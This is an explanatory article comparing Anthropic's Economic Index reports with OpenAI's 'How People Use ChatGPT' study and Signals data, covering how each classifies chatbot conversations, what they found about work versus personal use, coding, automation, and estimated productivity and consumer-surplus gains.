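# Anthropic's Economic Index and OpenAI's "How People Use ChatGPT": what chatbot conversations show about AI's economic impact

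## How the two companies turn conversations into statistics

Anthropic and OpenAI are American artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. In 2025 each company used very large samples of real conversations to study what people use its chatbot for, both at work and in the rest of their lives, and published the results.

Most earlier research started with the tasks that make up an occupation and estimated how many of them AI could do, a quantity economists call the occupation's "exposure". *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such attempts. One researcher measured the overlap between patents and job descriptions. Another team used language models to rate tasks, and predicted that 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by such models. These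 are forecasts of what AI could do, which may differ from how people use it. A worker in a highly exposed job may never open a chatbot, and people may use chatbots heavily for things that aren't in any job description.

The paper by Handa and colleagues was the first report of the Anthropic Economic Index ("the Index"), a series that Anthropic began in February 2025. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a much larger instalment published on 15 September 2025, updated the figures and added data on countries and business customers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) has the same date and is a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American economics research organisation. Since February 2026, OpenAI has continued the study's measurements in a public data series called OpenAI Signals. Claude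 looked like a tool for work and ChatGPT like a mostly personal one, but the two companies counted different things.

### Labels, tasks and privacy

Both companies used classifiers, which in these studies are language models given written instructions to put each conversation or message into a category. For work tasks, both took their categories from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks and activities that make up each occupation.

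Anthropic used the most detailed level of O*NET, which has nearly 20,000 task statements such as "modify existing software to correct errors". That list is too long to give a model at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged it as a tree with 12 broad branches, 474 narrower ones and the individual tasks at the tips. Claude picked a broad branch, then a narrower one, then a task. The researchers then added up the counts by occupation, splitting them evenly when occupations shared a task, so 300 conversations on a task common to three occupations added 100 to each. The labels describe requests rather than the people making them, so someone planning their own meals may be counted under the work of dietitians, as Handa and colleagues point out.

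OpenAI sorted messages at a coarser level, using O*NET's "intermediate work activities", which its researchers extended slightly to make 333 categories. Activities like "resolve computer problems" are part of many occupations, so the researchers needed separate information about users' jobs to learn in which occupations people use ChatGPT for them.

In both studies, the researchers saw only totals, not the sampled conversations. Anthropic used Clio, an in-house system in which Claude extracts attributes from each conversation and only aggregates are released. The results include a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. For categories that Claude builds from the conversations, without O*NET, Appel and colleagues raised the minimum to 500 conversations and 250 accounts. Rare uses therefore disappear from the published data, where a task with 14 conversations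 looks the same as one with none.

OpenAI stripped identifying details from messages before classifying them. *How People Use ChatGPT* also describes a "data clean room", a secure environment where the researchers could relate message categories to users' employment and education without direct access to any individual's record. They published no figures for groups of fewer than 100 users.

### What went into the samples

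| | First Index report | Index report, September 2025 | ChatGPT paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 1 million conversations | 1 million conversations, plus separate business traffic | Messages from over 1.1 million conversations |
| Dates | 16–23 December 2024 | 4–11 August 2025 | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Unit | A whole conversation | A whole conversation; for business traffic, one request and its response | One user message, read with up to ten earlier ones |
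| Plans | Free and Pro | Free and Pro; API customers separately | Free, Plus and Pro |
| Left out | Business customers; conversations with no possible link to a job task | Team and Enterprise accounts; conversations flagged as possible safety violations | Business accounts; users under 18, logged out, banned or opted out of model training; deleted accounts |

The business traffic in the September report came through Anthropic's API, which lets software send requests to Claude without a person typing them into a chat window. A company might use it to have Claude process thousands of invoices.

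The dates in the table matter because the two companies' samples cover different lengths of time. Each Index report rests mainly on a single week, and the first of those weeks ended two days before Christmas. Handa and colleagues concede that a week may not represent longer periods. The ChatGPT sample covers more than a year, including both school terms and holidays.

The first Index report also filtered its conversations. Before assigning a task, Claude judged whether a conversation could "possibly involve an occupational task", and the researchers dropped those that could not. The test is loose enough that many personal requests pass, but it removes small talk and much else. OpenAI's researchers kept every kind of message from the accounts they covered.

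OpenAI classified individual messages rather than whole conversations, partly for practical reasons. Some people use ChatGPT in one long conversation that jumps between topics, so a single label for it would mean little. Because a message on its own often lacks context, OpenAI let the classifying model also read up to ten messages before it.

OpenAI sampled messages differently for "How People Use ChatGPT" than it does for Signals. For the paper, it sampled conversations evenly and then chose a random message from each, so a forty-message conversation was no more likely to contribute than a one-message conversation. For Signals, it samples evenly over messages, which makes the longer conversation forty times as likely to contribute. OpenAI warns that some reported shares differ as a result, so a trend line that joins the two series may partly reflect the change in sampling.

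### The categories

Anthropic sorts each conversation into one of five interaction types and groups these into automation and augmentation. In the two automation types, the user hands Claude a task and contributes little beyond feedback. In a *directive* conversation, Claude completes a task such as reformatting a document with minimal back-and-forth. In a *feedback loop*, the user keeps returning with results from outside the chat, typically error messages from running a program.

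Augmentation has three patterns. In *task iteration*, the user and Claude refine a piece of work together. For example, the user asks for a marketing plan, likes the start, and asks Claude to add concrete metrics. In *learning*, the user wants an explanation. In *validation*, the user has done the work and wants Claude to check it. Task iteration can be hard to tell from a feedback loop because both involve repeated exchanges. The difference is whether the user mainly relays what happened or mainly shapes the output.

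In economics, automation usually means that a machine substitutes for labour, but Anthropic's classifier analyses only the chat. A user may later rewrite half of a "directive" draft, and Handa and colleagues note that the true share of augmentation may therefore be higher than the share they measured.

OpenAI instead sorts messages by what the user wants from the reply. In *Asking* messages, the user seeks information or advice, either to be better informed or to make a decision. In *Doing* messages, the user requests an output, such as an email, a table or some code. In *Expressing* messages, the user voices a view or a feeling without seeking information or requesting an output. Asking and Doing don't correspond to Anthropic's categories of augmentation and automation. For example, if a user asks for a draft and then spends an hour improving it with the model, the requests are all Doing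 messages, but Anthropic would probably classify the conversation as task iteration.

OpenAI also uses a model to classify messages as work or non-work. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) reused the model's instructions on public data and reprint them in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*. The model answers 1 if the user's latest message seems "likely to be related to doing some work/employment" and 0 otherwise. The example of a 1 is a request to rewrite a complaint to the human resources department, and the example of a 0 is a question about whether ice reduces pimples. The model has no information about the user's occupation. It also has no separate label for coursework, although a 2026 edition of the Index does separate work, coursework and personal use.

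The last OpenAI scheme has 24 topics, in groups such as Writing, Practical Guidance, Seeking Information, Technical Help, Multimedia and Self-Expression. Less obviously, translation belongs to Writing, tutoring to Practical Guidance, and recipes to Seeking Information.

### One broken script, counted twice

Suppose a user pastes in a script that crashes and asks the chatbot to fix it. The chatbot returns a working version. The user then asks why the original failed, reads the answer and leaves.

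For Anthropic this is one conversation. It passes the filter, because debugging is a job task whether or not this user does it for a living. Claude works down the tree to a single O*NET task, probably one about correcting errors in software, and the conversation adds to the tally for the occupations that share that task. Then it needs a single interaction type. The request for a fix is directive and the follow-up is learning. Anthropic's instructions call for the pattern that appears most often, which does not help much when each appears once. If the model settles on directive, the conversation counts as automation. If it settles on learning, the same conversation counts as augmentation. (It may also answer "None" when unsure, and the first report's instructions encourage it to do so liberally.)

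OpenAI treats the two messages separately, labeling the first as Doing and the second as Asking. The classifier also reads the first message when it labels the second, which gives it the necessary context. Both messages probably fall under the computer programming topic, which includes debugging and explaining programming concepts. Whether they count as work depends on clues in the text, so a script that processes a payroll will look like employment and one that sorts holiday photographs will not. The ChatGPT paper's sample uses one of the two messages, chosen at random, to represent the conversation.

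Had a programmer's software sent the same two requests through Anthropic's API, Anthropic would have had two records as well.

### How far the labels match human judgement

Privacy rules barred staff at both companies from reading a random sample of their users' conversations, so both companies checked their classifiers on substitute data.

Anthropic's policy lets researchers read conversations on which users have submitted feedback. Handa and colleagues used 150 of these to check the task labels and 150 to check the interaction types. They judged the task label acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the broadest level of the task tree, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% for individual tasks, and they agreed with the interaction type in 90.7%. They also repeated the occupational analysis by labelling clusters of similar conversations instead of single ones. The results of the two methods correlated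 at 0.95 or better for broad occupational categories but at as little as 0.47 for individual tasks, so claims about software work in general are more reliable than claims about a single O*NET task.

The results also depend on which model classifies the conversations. For the September report, Anthropic switched its classifier from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4. When Appel and colleagues ran the older model on the same August data, the share of automation was four percentage points lower, so a small change between reports could come from the classifier rather than from how people use Claude.

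OpenAI's researchers tested their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose creators offered free access in return for permission to record. They reported agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90% of messages and would have agreed on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The tutorial *Inter-Annotator Agreement* reproduces the paper's results:

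| Judgement | Messages | Humans with each other | Model with the most common human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 149 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, Doing or Expressing | 149 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Broad topic | 149 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| O*NET intermediate activity | 100 | 0.37 | not available |

The model does well on the first two judgements, though its apparent advantage over the humans is partly due to the method, since a vote among several people is more consistent than any one person's judgement. The bottom row is worrying because people often named different work activities for the same message, and no classifier can be very accurate when the people judging it disagree on the answer.

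Anthropic's 90.7% and OpenAI's 0.74 are not comparable, so they are not evidence that Anthropic's classifier is more accurate. Anthropic's reviewers looked at a label and judged whether it was the best one, and the 90.7% is not corrected for chance agreement. OpenAI's 0.74 comes from comparing independent answers.

### Who did the work, and who can check it

Each company produced its study largely with its own staff, and so in effect paid for research on its own product. Anthropic employees wrote both Index reports, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote the first. The ChatGPT paper has seven authors, six of whom listed an OpenAI affiliation, some alongside a post at Duke or Harvard. The seventh was David Deming, a Harvard economist. Harvard's ethics board approved the ChatGPT study, and Chatterji and colleagues offer their code on request.

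Both companies let outsiders download a fair amount of aggregated data. Anthropic has published data with the Index from the start. The September 2025 release gives usage by O*NET task for Claude and for the API, the mix of interaction types within each task, and a breakdown by country and US state for Claude only. OpenAI's equivalent is Signals. The current edition, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), has a licence that lets anyone reuse the data with attribution. It includes monthly shares of messages by O*NET activity, and by late 2026 OpenAI had extended the series to September 2026.

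Outside researchers cannot relabel the companies' underlying conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) make this complaint about both companies in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a separate study with the same title as OpenAI's. To get around the problem, they paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in all, and sorted those using the two companies' categories. This made their data independent of the companies, but limited the sample to people who do paid online piecework. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' own figures: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

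Anthropic has partly addressed the objection. In a 2026 pilot, it let outside research groups study their own questions using roughly 250,000 conversations each, through a tool that returns only aggregate results, never the text. Anthropic kept the right to review results for privacy, misuse, confidentiality and accuracy, but the groups may publish findings it dislikes.

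## What Anthropic found about Claude

Anthropic published six Index reports between February 2025 and June 2026. As of mid-November 2026, it listed the Index as last updated on 26 June. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a later study outside the series, draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

### Coding moves to the API

Coding was the largest use of Claude in every sample from the first report to February 2026. The category covers the tasks of O*NET's "computer and mathematical" occupations, and most of it is programming. In the first report it made up 37% of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, although only about 4% of American workers hold such jobs. Handa and colleagues found that arts, design and media tasks came second, at about 10%, and that very few conversations involved physical labour.

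The coding share rose to 40% in March 2025, just after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was particularly strong at programming. *Insights from Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (Anthropic, 2025) also noted more use for education and science. The coding share then fell to 36% in August and 34% in November, and was 35% in February 2026.

These movements are small, and the figures are too imprecise for a change of a point or two between reports to be worth interpreting. The January report, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), gives the November share as 34% in one chapter and 36% in another. The March report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), gives 35% for February but also describes an 18% decline since August, which would leave about 30%. The calculations presumably use different bases.

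Over the same period, coding's share of API traffic grew from 44% in August to 46% in November. By February it was roughly half, 14% above the August level. Much of this traffic comes from Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works directly on a programmer's files. Its requests go through the API, so when programmers switch from the chat window to Claude Code, their work moves from the chat sample to the API sample.

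The switch also changes how work is counted, because Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls. A bug that once produced one conversation on Claude.ai may now produce dozens of records. The API share therefore probably overstates how fast coding is growing, while the Claude.ai share leaves out growth that has moved elsewhere.

Educational tasks also grew, from 9% of Claude.ai conversations in the first report to 15% in November 2025. In the API, office and administrative tasks rose three percentage points between August and November, to 13%, as businesses used Claude to sort email, process invoices and write sales messages.

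### Delegation rose, then fell back

| Share of Claude.ai conversations | First report | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| All automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| All augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |

The columns add up to less than 100% because some conversations fit neither group. Handa and colleagues originally published 43% automation and 57% augmentation for the first sample, apparently after excluding those conversations.

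In August 2025, automation exceeded augmentation for the first time, and Appel and colleagues offered two explanations. Better models may get more things right at the first attempt, so users have less to follow up, or users may have learned to trust Claude with whole tasks. They thought the difference mattered for jobs. If models are becoming able to do more, workers who perform those tasks risk losing them, but if people are learning to delegate well, the workers who learn fastest could earn more. The coding data gave some support to the first explanation, as tasks that create new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations and debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%.

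By November, more than half of the rise in directive use had disappeared. Anthropic concluded that the August data had overstated the speed of the change but that the underlying trend was still towards automation, since automation's share was 45%, up from the original 41%. This four-point gap is weak evidence of a trend, because a change of classifier had shifted the August figure by the same amount, and Anthropic changed the classifier again for November, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly again.

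Claude also changed between August and November, gaining file creation, a persistent memory and a way to customise workflows. Anthropic suggests that these features may have encouraged people to stay involved in the work. The August rise in directive use may still have been real, since Appel and colleagues also found it with the older classifier and across many kinds of task. But three readings can't establish a trend when both the product and the way of measuring its use were changing.

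Later data also count against the idea that people delegate more as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 sample, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to give directive instructions and more likely to refine work with Claude over several turns. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about five percentage points overall and three when Anthropic compared users on the same narrow task. They may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it before the sample was taken.

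Businesses delegate far more through the API. In August 2025, 77% of API records showed automation and 12% augmentation. Software typically sends an input, takes the output and moves on, so a high automation share is unsurprising. The share is also higher because each record covers a single request and response, which gives little opportunity to detect people refining a piece of work.

The API's automation share was still about three-quarters in November, but Anthropic reports a sharp fall in February. That fall seems at odds with the same report's statement that coding is moving from "augmentative usage in Claude.ai to more automated workflows" in the API. One possible reason is Claude Code, since a programmer who steers and corrects Claude leaves records that look less automated than those from an invoice-processing system.

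For the June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) used a slightly different measure, rating from 1 to 5 how much of the decision-making users leave to Claude. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, a newer product in which Claude carries out longer office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output. For example, the median session that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Some of the delegation that seemed to vanish from Claude.ai after August may have moved to another product.

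Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users in 2026 and linked their answers to their usage. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, and those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. The sample is far from representative. About 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, only 12% were women, and Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions.

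### Work, coursework and personal use

The Index did not directly measure why people used Claude until the January 2026 report. Anthropic asked Claude to sort conversations in the November 2025 sample by purpose, and 46% were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal use. In the API sample, 74% were for work. Even among requests for help with software development on Claude.ai, only 64% were for work, so the coding share is a poor measure of professional use.

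By February 2026, personal use had risen to 42% and coursework had fallen to 12%, while work remained at about 46%, as in November. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays in some countries, and part of the rise in personal use to many new casual users, who asked about topics such as sports results and the weather. Among the newest users, 44% of conversations were personal, compared with 38% among people who had signed up a year earlier.

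For the June report, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling. Personal use was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, or about 39% on average if every day counts equally. That average is not directly comparable with February's 42%, because the June figures combine chat with Cowork. Continuous sampling also showed how an unusual week could distort a one-week sample. On 14 April, the day before the American tax filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

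Anthropic also began to classify what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures are consistent with the larger coding shares in earlier reports, since a programmer who asks why a script failed has a coding task but receives an explanation.

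### Occupations and countries

In the first report, 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in the Claude data. By November 2025 the figure was 49%, and it barely changed in February. But the later figures count every task that had appeared in any report so far, so they cannot fall.

A task can also appear in Claude conversations without being a large part of the job. In the January 2026 report, Anthropic therefore weighted tasks by how much of a worker's time they take and how often Claude succeeds at them. Data entry workers rank near the top on this measure even though only two of their nine tasks appear, because one of them, entering data from documents, takes up most of their day. Microbiologists rank lower than a simple count of tasks would suggest, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the hands-on laboratory work that takes most of their time.

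Anthropic then asked what would remain of each job if the tasks seen in Claude conversations disappeared. Those tasks require an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the American economy, so the remaining work would require less education on average. Travel agents would lose itinerary planning and keep ticket printing and payment collection. Property managers, by contrast, would lose routine record-keeping and keep negotiations. This is a thought experiment, and Anthropic concedes that it is unclear how a conversation matched to the task of lecturing would shorten a teacher's lectures.

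Use is very uneven between countries. In August 2025, Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times. Over half of Indian use was coding, compared with roughly a third worldwide. People in countries with heavier use delegated less, even after Appel and colleagues adjusted for the mix of tasks. Within the United States, the gaps between states have been narrowing. Anthropic estimated in its January 2026 report that they would close in two to five years, but raised the estimate to five to nine years in its March report.

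### From minutes saved to national productivity

Anthropic first estimated what AI could do for the whole American economy in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which used 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai. Claude read each conversation and estimated how long the task would take a person alone and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would take an average of about 90 minutes alone, and Claude cut the time for individual tasks by about 80%.

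To get from there to the economy, Anthropic expresses the saving on each task as a logarithm and weights it by the task's share of the national wage bill. That share depends on how much time each occupation spends on the task, which Claude also estimates, and on how much the occupation is paid in total. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* reports that the employment data are official American figures for May 2024. The sum is:

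total gain = Σ (task's share of wages × ln(time without AI / time with AI))

Suppose a task that took 60 minutes now takes 12, so it is done five times as fast. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so if the task accounts for 0.1% of all wages, it adds about 0.16% to productivity. The formula treats tasks that do not appear in the data as adding nothing. It rests on Hulten's theorem, which says that a gain in one activity raises total productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. The theorem is exact only for small changes, so the estimate for an 80% cut in time is approximate.

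Anthropic treats the total as a one-off gain spread over ten years, and assumes that businesses invest more as the gain arrives. This would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, roughly doubling the recent American rate. The estimate assumes that AI is widely adopted but that the models do not improve, and Anthropic says it is not a prediction.

In the January 2026 report, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations and again got 1.8 points a year. The larger sample contains many more rare tasks, so Anthropic had to decide which to include. It counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations because that cut-off reproduced the earlier result, according to a note in the report, so the match is not independent confirmation. If it had included every task that appeared at least 15 times, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year.

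The report also makes two downward adjustments. For failed tasks, Anthropic multiplies each task's logarithmic saving by Claude's success rate on that task. It also allows for bottlenecks, since a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom. Here Anthropic first combines the tasks within each occupation:

job speed-up = (Σ share of time × task speed-up^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

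The parameter σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Suppose a job is split equally between a task that AI makes five times faster and one that it doesn't affect. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to the original method and the whole job becomes 2.2 times faster. If σ is 0.5, the unaffected task limits the gain, and the job becomes only 1.7 times faster.

| Extra annual productivity growth, percentage points | Claude.ai data | API data |
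|---|---|---|
| Time savings only | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for failed tasks and bottlenecks (σ = 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Anthropic also tried σ at 1.5, which assumes workers can shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most. This gives 2.2 to 2.6 points before allowing for failure. The conversations don't show which value of σ is right, so the range depends on which value is assumed.

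The report's averages for Claude.ai illustrate how much failures can reduce the time saved. By Claude's estimates, a typical task would take a person 3.1 hours alone and 15 minutes with Claude, an apparent saving of 2.85 hours. But Claude judges only 67% of the tasks successful. If a failed attempt yields nothing and the user must then do the whole task alone, the expected saving is 0.67 × 3.1 − 0.25, or about 1.8 hours. For the API, where a task takes 1.7 hours alone and 5 minutes with Claude, and 49% succeed, the same calculation gives about 45 minutes instead of 1 hour 37 minutes. This is only an illustration, since it combines averages across very different tasks. It is also harsher than Anthropic's adjustment, which counts a failure as no gain but does not subtract the time lost.

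Longer tasks fail more often. In the API data, the success rate falls from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for those that would take five hours or more. The decline is much slower on Claude.ai, perhaps because users can correct Claude along the way. If users avoid tasks that they expect Claude to fail, both sets of success rates overstate how often Claude would succeed on a random sample of their work.

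Claude itself judges both how long tasks take and whether they succeed. Anthropic compared Claude's success labels with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, and found in earlier work that Claude's time estimates correlate with actual times for software tasks. Anthropic describes the measures as right in direction but not exact. They can also vary considerably between studies. Claude's estimates of how long a task takes without AI averaged 90 minutes in the November 2025 study and 3.1 hours in the January 2026 report, though both used Claude.ai conversations from the autumn of 2025.

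## What OpenAI found about ChatGPT

In July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million users, roughly 10% of the world's adults, who sent 18 billion messages a week. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022, grew faster in lower-income countries. About 80% of early users had typically masculine first names, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, but by June 2025 typically feminine names were slightly more common. People aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of adults' messages.

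### Work use grew while its share fell

The ChatGPT paper's best-known result is that the share of messages related to work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, while the total number of messages rose almost sixfold.

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |
| Work | about 210 million (47%) | about 710 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
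| Non-work | about 240 million (53%) | about 1,920 million (73%) | 8 times |

People were using ChatGPT for work far more than a year earlier, but their personal use had grown even faster, so the share of messages about work fell from 47% to 27%. With that drop, the total number of messages had to grow 1.74 times for the number of work messages to stay level, and it grew much more than that.

The percentages are also shares of messages, not users. Asia Business Daily's *"Make a PPT" to "Recommend a Restaurant"* (2025) incorrectly reported them as the proportion of users who use ChatGPT for work. Someone who sends one work message and three personal ones uses ChatGPT for work, but only a quarter of their messages are for work.

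The falling share of work messages came mostly from existing users changing their habits, rather than from later users being more casual. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and followed each group over time. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use came from within these groups. Some work messages may also have left the sample, because when an employer buys business accounts, its staff's work messages disappear from the consumer data while their personal messages remain. But this can't explain the eightfold growth in personal messages.

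OpenAI's later *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that people's use changes after they join. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence of change, because it counts every kind of task a user has ever tried and so can't fall.

### What the messages are about

Three topics made up nearly 80% of messages: Practical Guidance (28.3%), Writing (28.1%) and Seeking Information (21.3%). Practical Guidance covers advice tailored to the user, such as a workout plan, while Seeking Information is closer to a web search. Tutoring and teaching alone made up 10.2% of all messages, or more than 260 million a day. Much of the non-work use is therefore probably study rather than leisure.

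Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages. Technical Help, the broader group that includes it, fell from nearly 12% of messages to 5% in a year. Multiplying those shares by the daily totals shows that the number of technical messages still rose, from about 54 million a day to about 130 million. Writing's share fell from 34% to 24%, while Seeking Information and Multimedia, which includes making images, gained share.

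Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. A *Harvard Business Review* article based on posts on forums such as Reddit and Quora had named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. People may be more likely to post about an emotional conversation with a chatbot than about asking it for a recipe, which would explain much of the difference.

Writing was the most common use at work, making up about 40% of work messages, while Technical Help made up about 10%. In about two-thirds of all Writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to change text they supplied, for example by editing or translating it, rather than write something new.

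Across the whole sample, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. Asking and Doing were about equal in mid-2024, but by July 2025 Asking had reached 52%. But Doing made up 56% of work messages. Most of these were requests for ChatGPT to write or change text, which accounted for about 35% of all work messages.

### Differences between occupations

Users with more education and those in well-paid professional jobs sent a larger share of their messages for work. The share was highest in computer and mathematical jobs and in management and business. Writing made up 52% of managers' work messages, while requests for technical help came mainly from people in technical jobs.

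The underlying activities differed less than the topics. "Making decisions and solving problems", one of O*NET's broad activities, ranked first or second in every occupational group with enough data. It ranked above selling among salespeople and above teaching among educators.

OpenAI has since studied how often people ask for help with work outside their own occupation. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8% of work messages concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. Among messages about occupation-specific tasks, the figure was 43.5%. Together, these percentages imply that only about 39% of work messages concerned occupation-specific tasks. The rest were presumably about tasks common to many jobs, such as tidying up an email.

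Chin and Richmond suggest that AI may be broadening people's roles. The percentages alone don't establish that, because people also did work outside their job descriptions before ChatGPT. A marketing manager who asks ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet formula may have struggled with it alone before.

### The figures through September 2026

OpenAI Signals shows that the work share has kept falling. Work made up 51.6% of consumer messages in July 2024 and 32.2% in September 2026, the latest month in the October release (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The share fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

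The 32.2% is comparable only with other figures in the same Signals release. OpenAI samples messages differently for Signals than it did for the ChatGPT paper, and it restated the earlier months when it enlarged the monthly sample to a million messages for the October release. Comparing the 32.2% with the paper's 27% for June 2025 would wrongly suggest that the work share had risen.

Signals contains shares and rankings but no message totals, so outsiders can't calculate how many work messages people now send. Total messages had to grow only 1.6-fold since July 2024 for the number of work messages to hold steady, and they grew almost sixfold in the year to June 2025. Work use of consumer accounts is therefore almost certainly well above its mid-2024 level, but the data don't show whether it has grown since mid-2025.

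The share of messages that are about work also varies by plan. In September 2026, about a quarter of messages on the Free plan were about work, compared with 42.4% on Go, a low-cost subscription. Practical Guidance was the largest topic that month at 28.1%, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). Writing had fallen to 21.4%, and coding help made up 4.6%.

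Signals leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges. The gap may be widening, since OpenAI thinks Codex is drawing technical work away from the chat product (*How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026*, 2026). Claude Code has had a similar effect on Anthropic's chat data.

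OpenAI covers organisations in a separate series, Enterprise Signals. It tracks adoption by industry and business function, and includes data on agentic work, in which AI carries out multi-step tasks. The 32.2% is therefore the work share of consumer messages only. The share for all use of OpenAI's products would be higher, but Signals doesn't show by how much.

### Does ChatGPT mainly help people decide?

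Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT creates economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. For example, a manager might ask which of two suppliers is riskier. The answer may lead to a better decision, even though the company can't sell it or send it to a customer.

Several results fit this view. Asking is the largest category overall, and in the paper it was growing faster than Doing. Decision-making also ranks near the top in very different occupations. It was the most common work use in the United States in the October 2026 data, at 21.6% of work messages, according to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026). Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work messages in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%.

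Doing is the predominant use of ChatGPT at work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it. The announcement presents this as part of a shift from questions to tasks. But the figure compares work with personal use, not one year with another, so it isn't evidence that Doing is growing.

The two sets of results can both be right, because OpenAI assigns the Doing label and the O*NET activity separately. If the manager asks for a table comparing the suppliers, her message is labeled Doing, but its O*NET activity may still be making decisions. Editing an email is a weaker example of decision support, because the user decides what to say and ChatGPT helps produce the text.

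The categories are also too loose to measure decision support precisely. OpenAI's instructions to the classifier include a question about who was president after Lincoln as an example of Asking, though few decisions depend on the answer. The O*NET activity includes solving problems as well as making decisions, and it comes from the labelling scheme on which human reviewers agreed least.

Even if every message were labeled correctly, message counts wouldn't measure how much each answer was worth. One good answer about whether to accept a job offer could be worth more than fifty edited emails, or the edits could save someone several hours a week. The data support the conclusion that people in many occupations use ChatGPT to help them decide. They don't establish that most of its value at work comes from this, and users ask for an output in more than half of work messages.

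### What use outside work is worth

Chatterji and colleagues also argue that ChatGPT affects activity outside paid work about as much as it affects paid work, and possibly more. Economists call much of this activity home production, which includes unpaid tasks such as cooking and helping a child with homework. Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, mostly excludes home production, so it doesn't rise when a free chatbot helps someone plan a week of meals in five minutes instead of an hour.

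One way to value such benefits is to measure consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for ChatGPT and pays $20 has a surplus of $10. If she used the free version instead and valued it just as much, her surplus would be $30.

*How People Use ChatGPT* cites an estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that generative AI produced $97 billion of consumer surplus for Americans in 2024. Collis and Brynjolfsson contrast this with about $7 billion of American revenue from generative AI at four leading companies, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) calculates that the surplus equals about 0.33% of American GDP.

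The estimate comes from a survey of 2,000 people at the end of 2024, which measured how much money users would need to give up generative AI tools for a month. A subscriber who gives up the tools also stops paying for them, so her answer already allows for the price and equals her surplus, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains. The average was $98, which gives:

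82.3 million users × $98 × 12 months ≈ $97 billion a year

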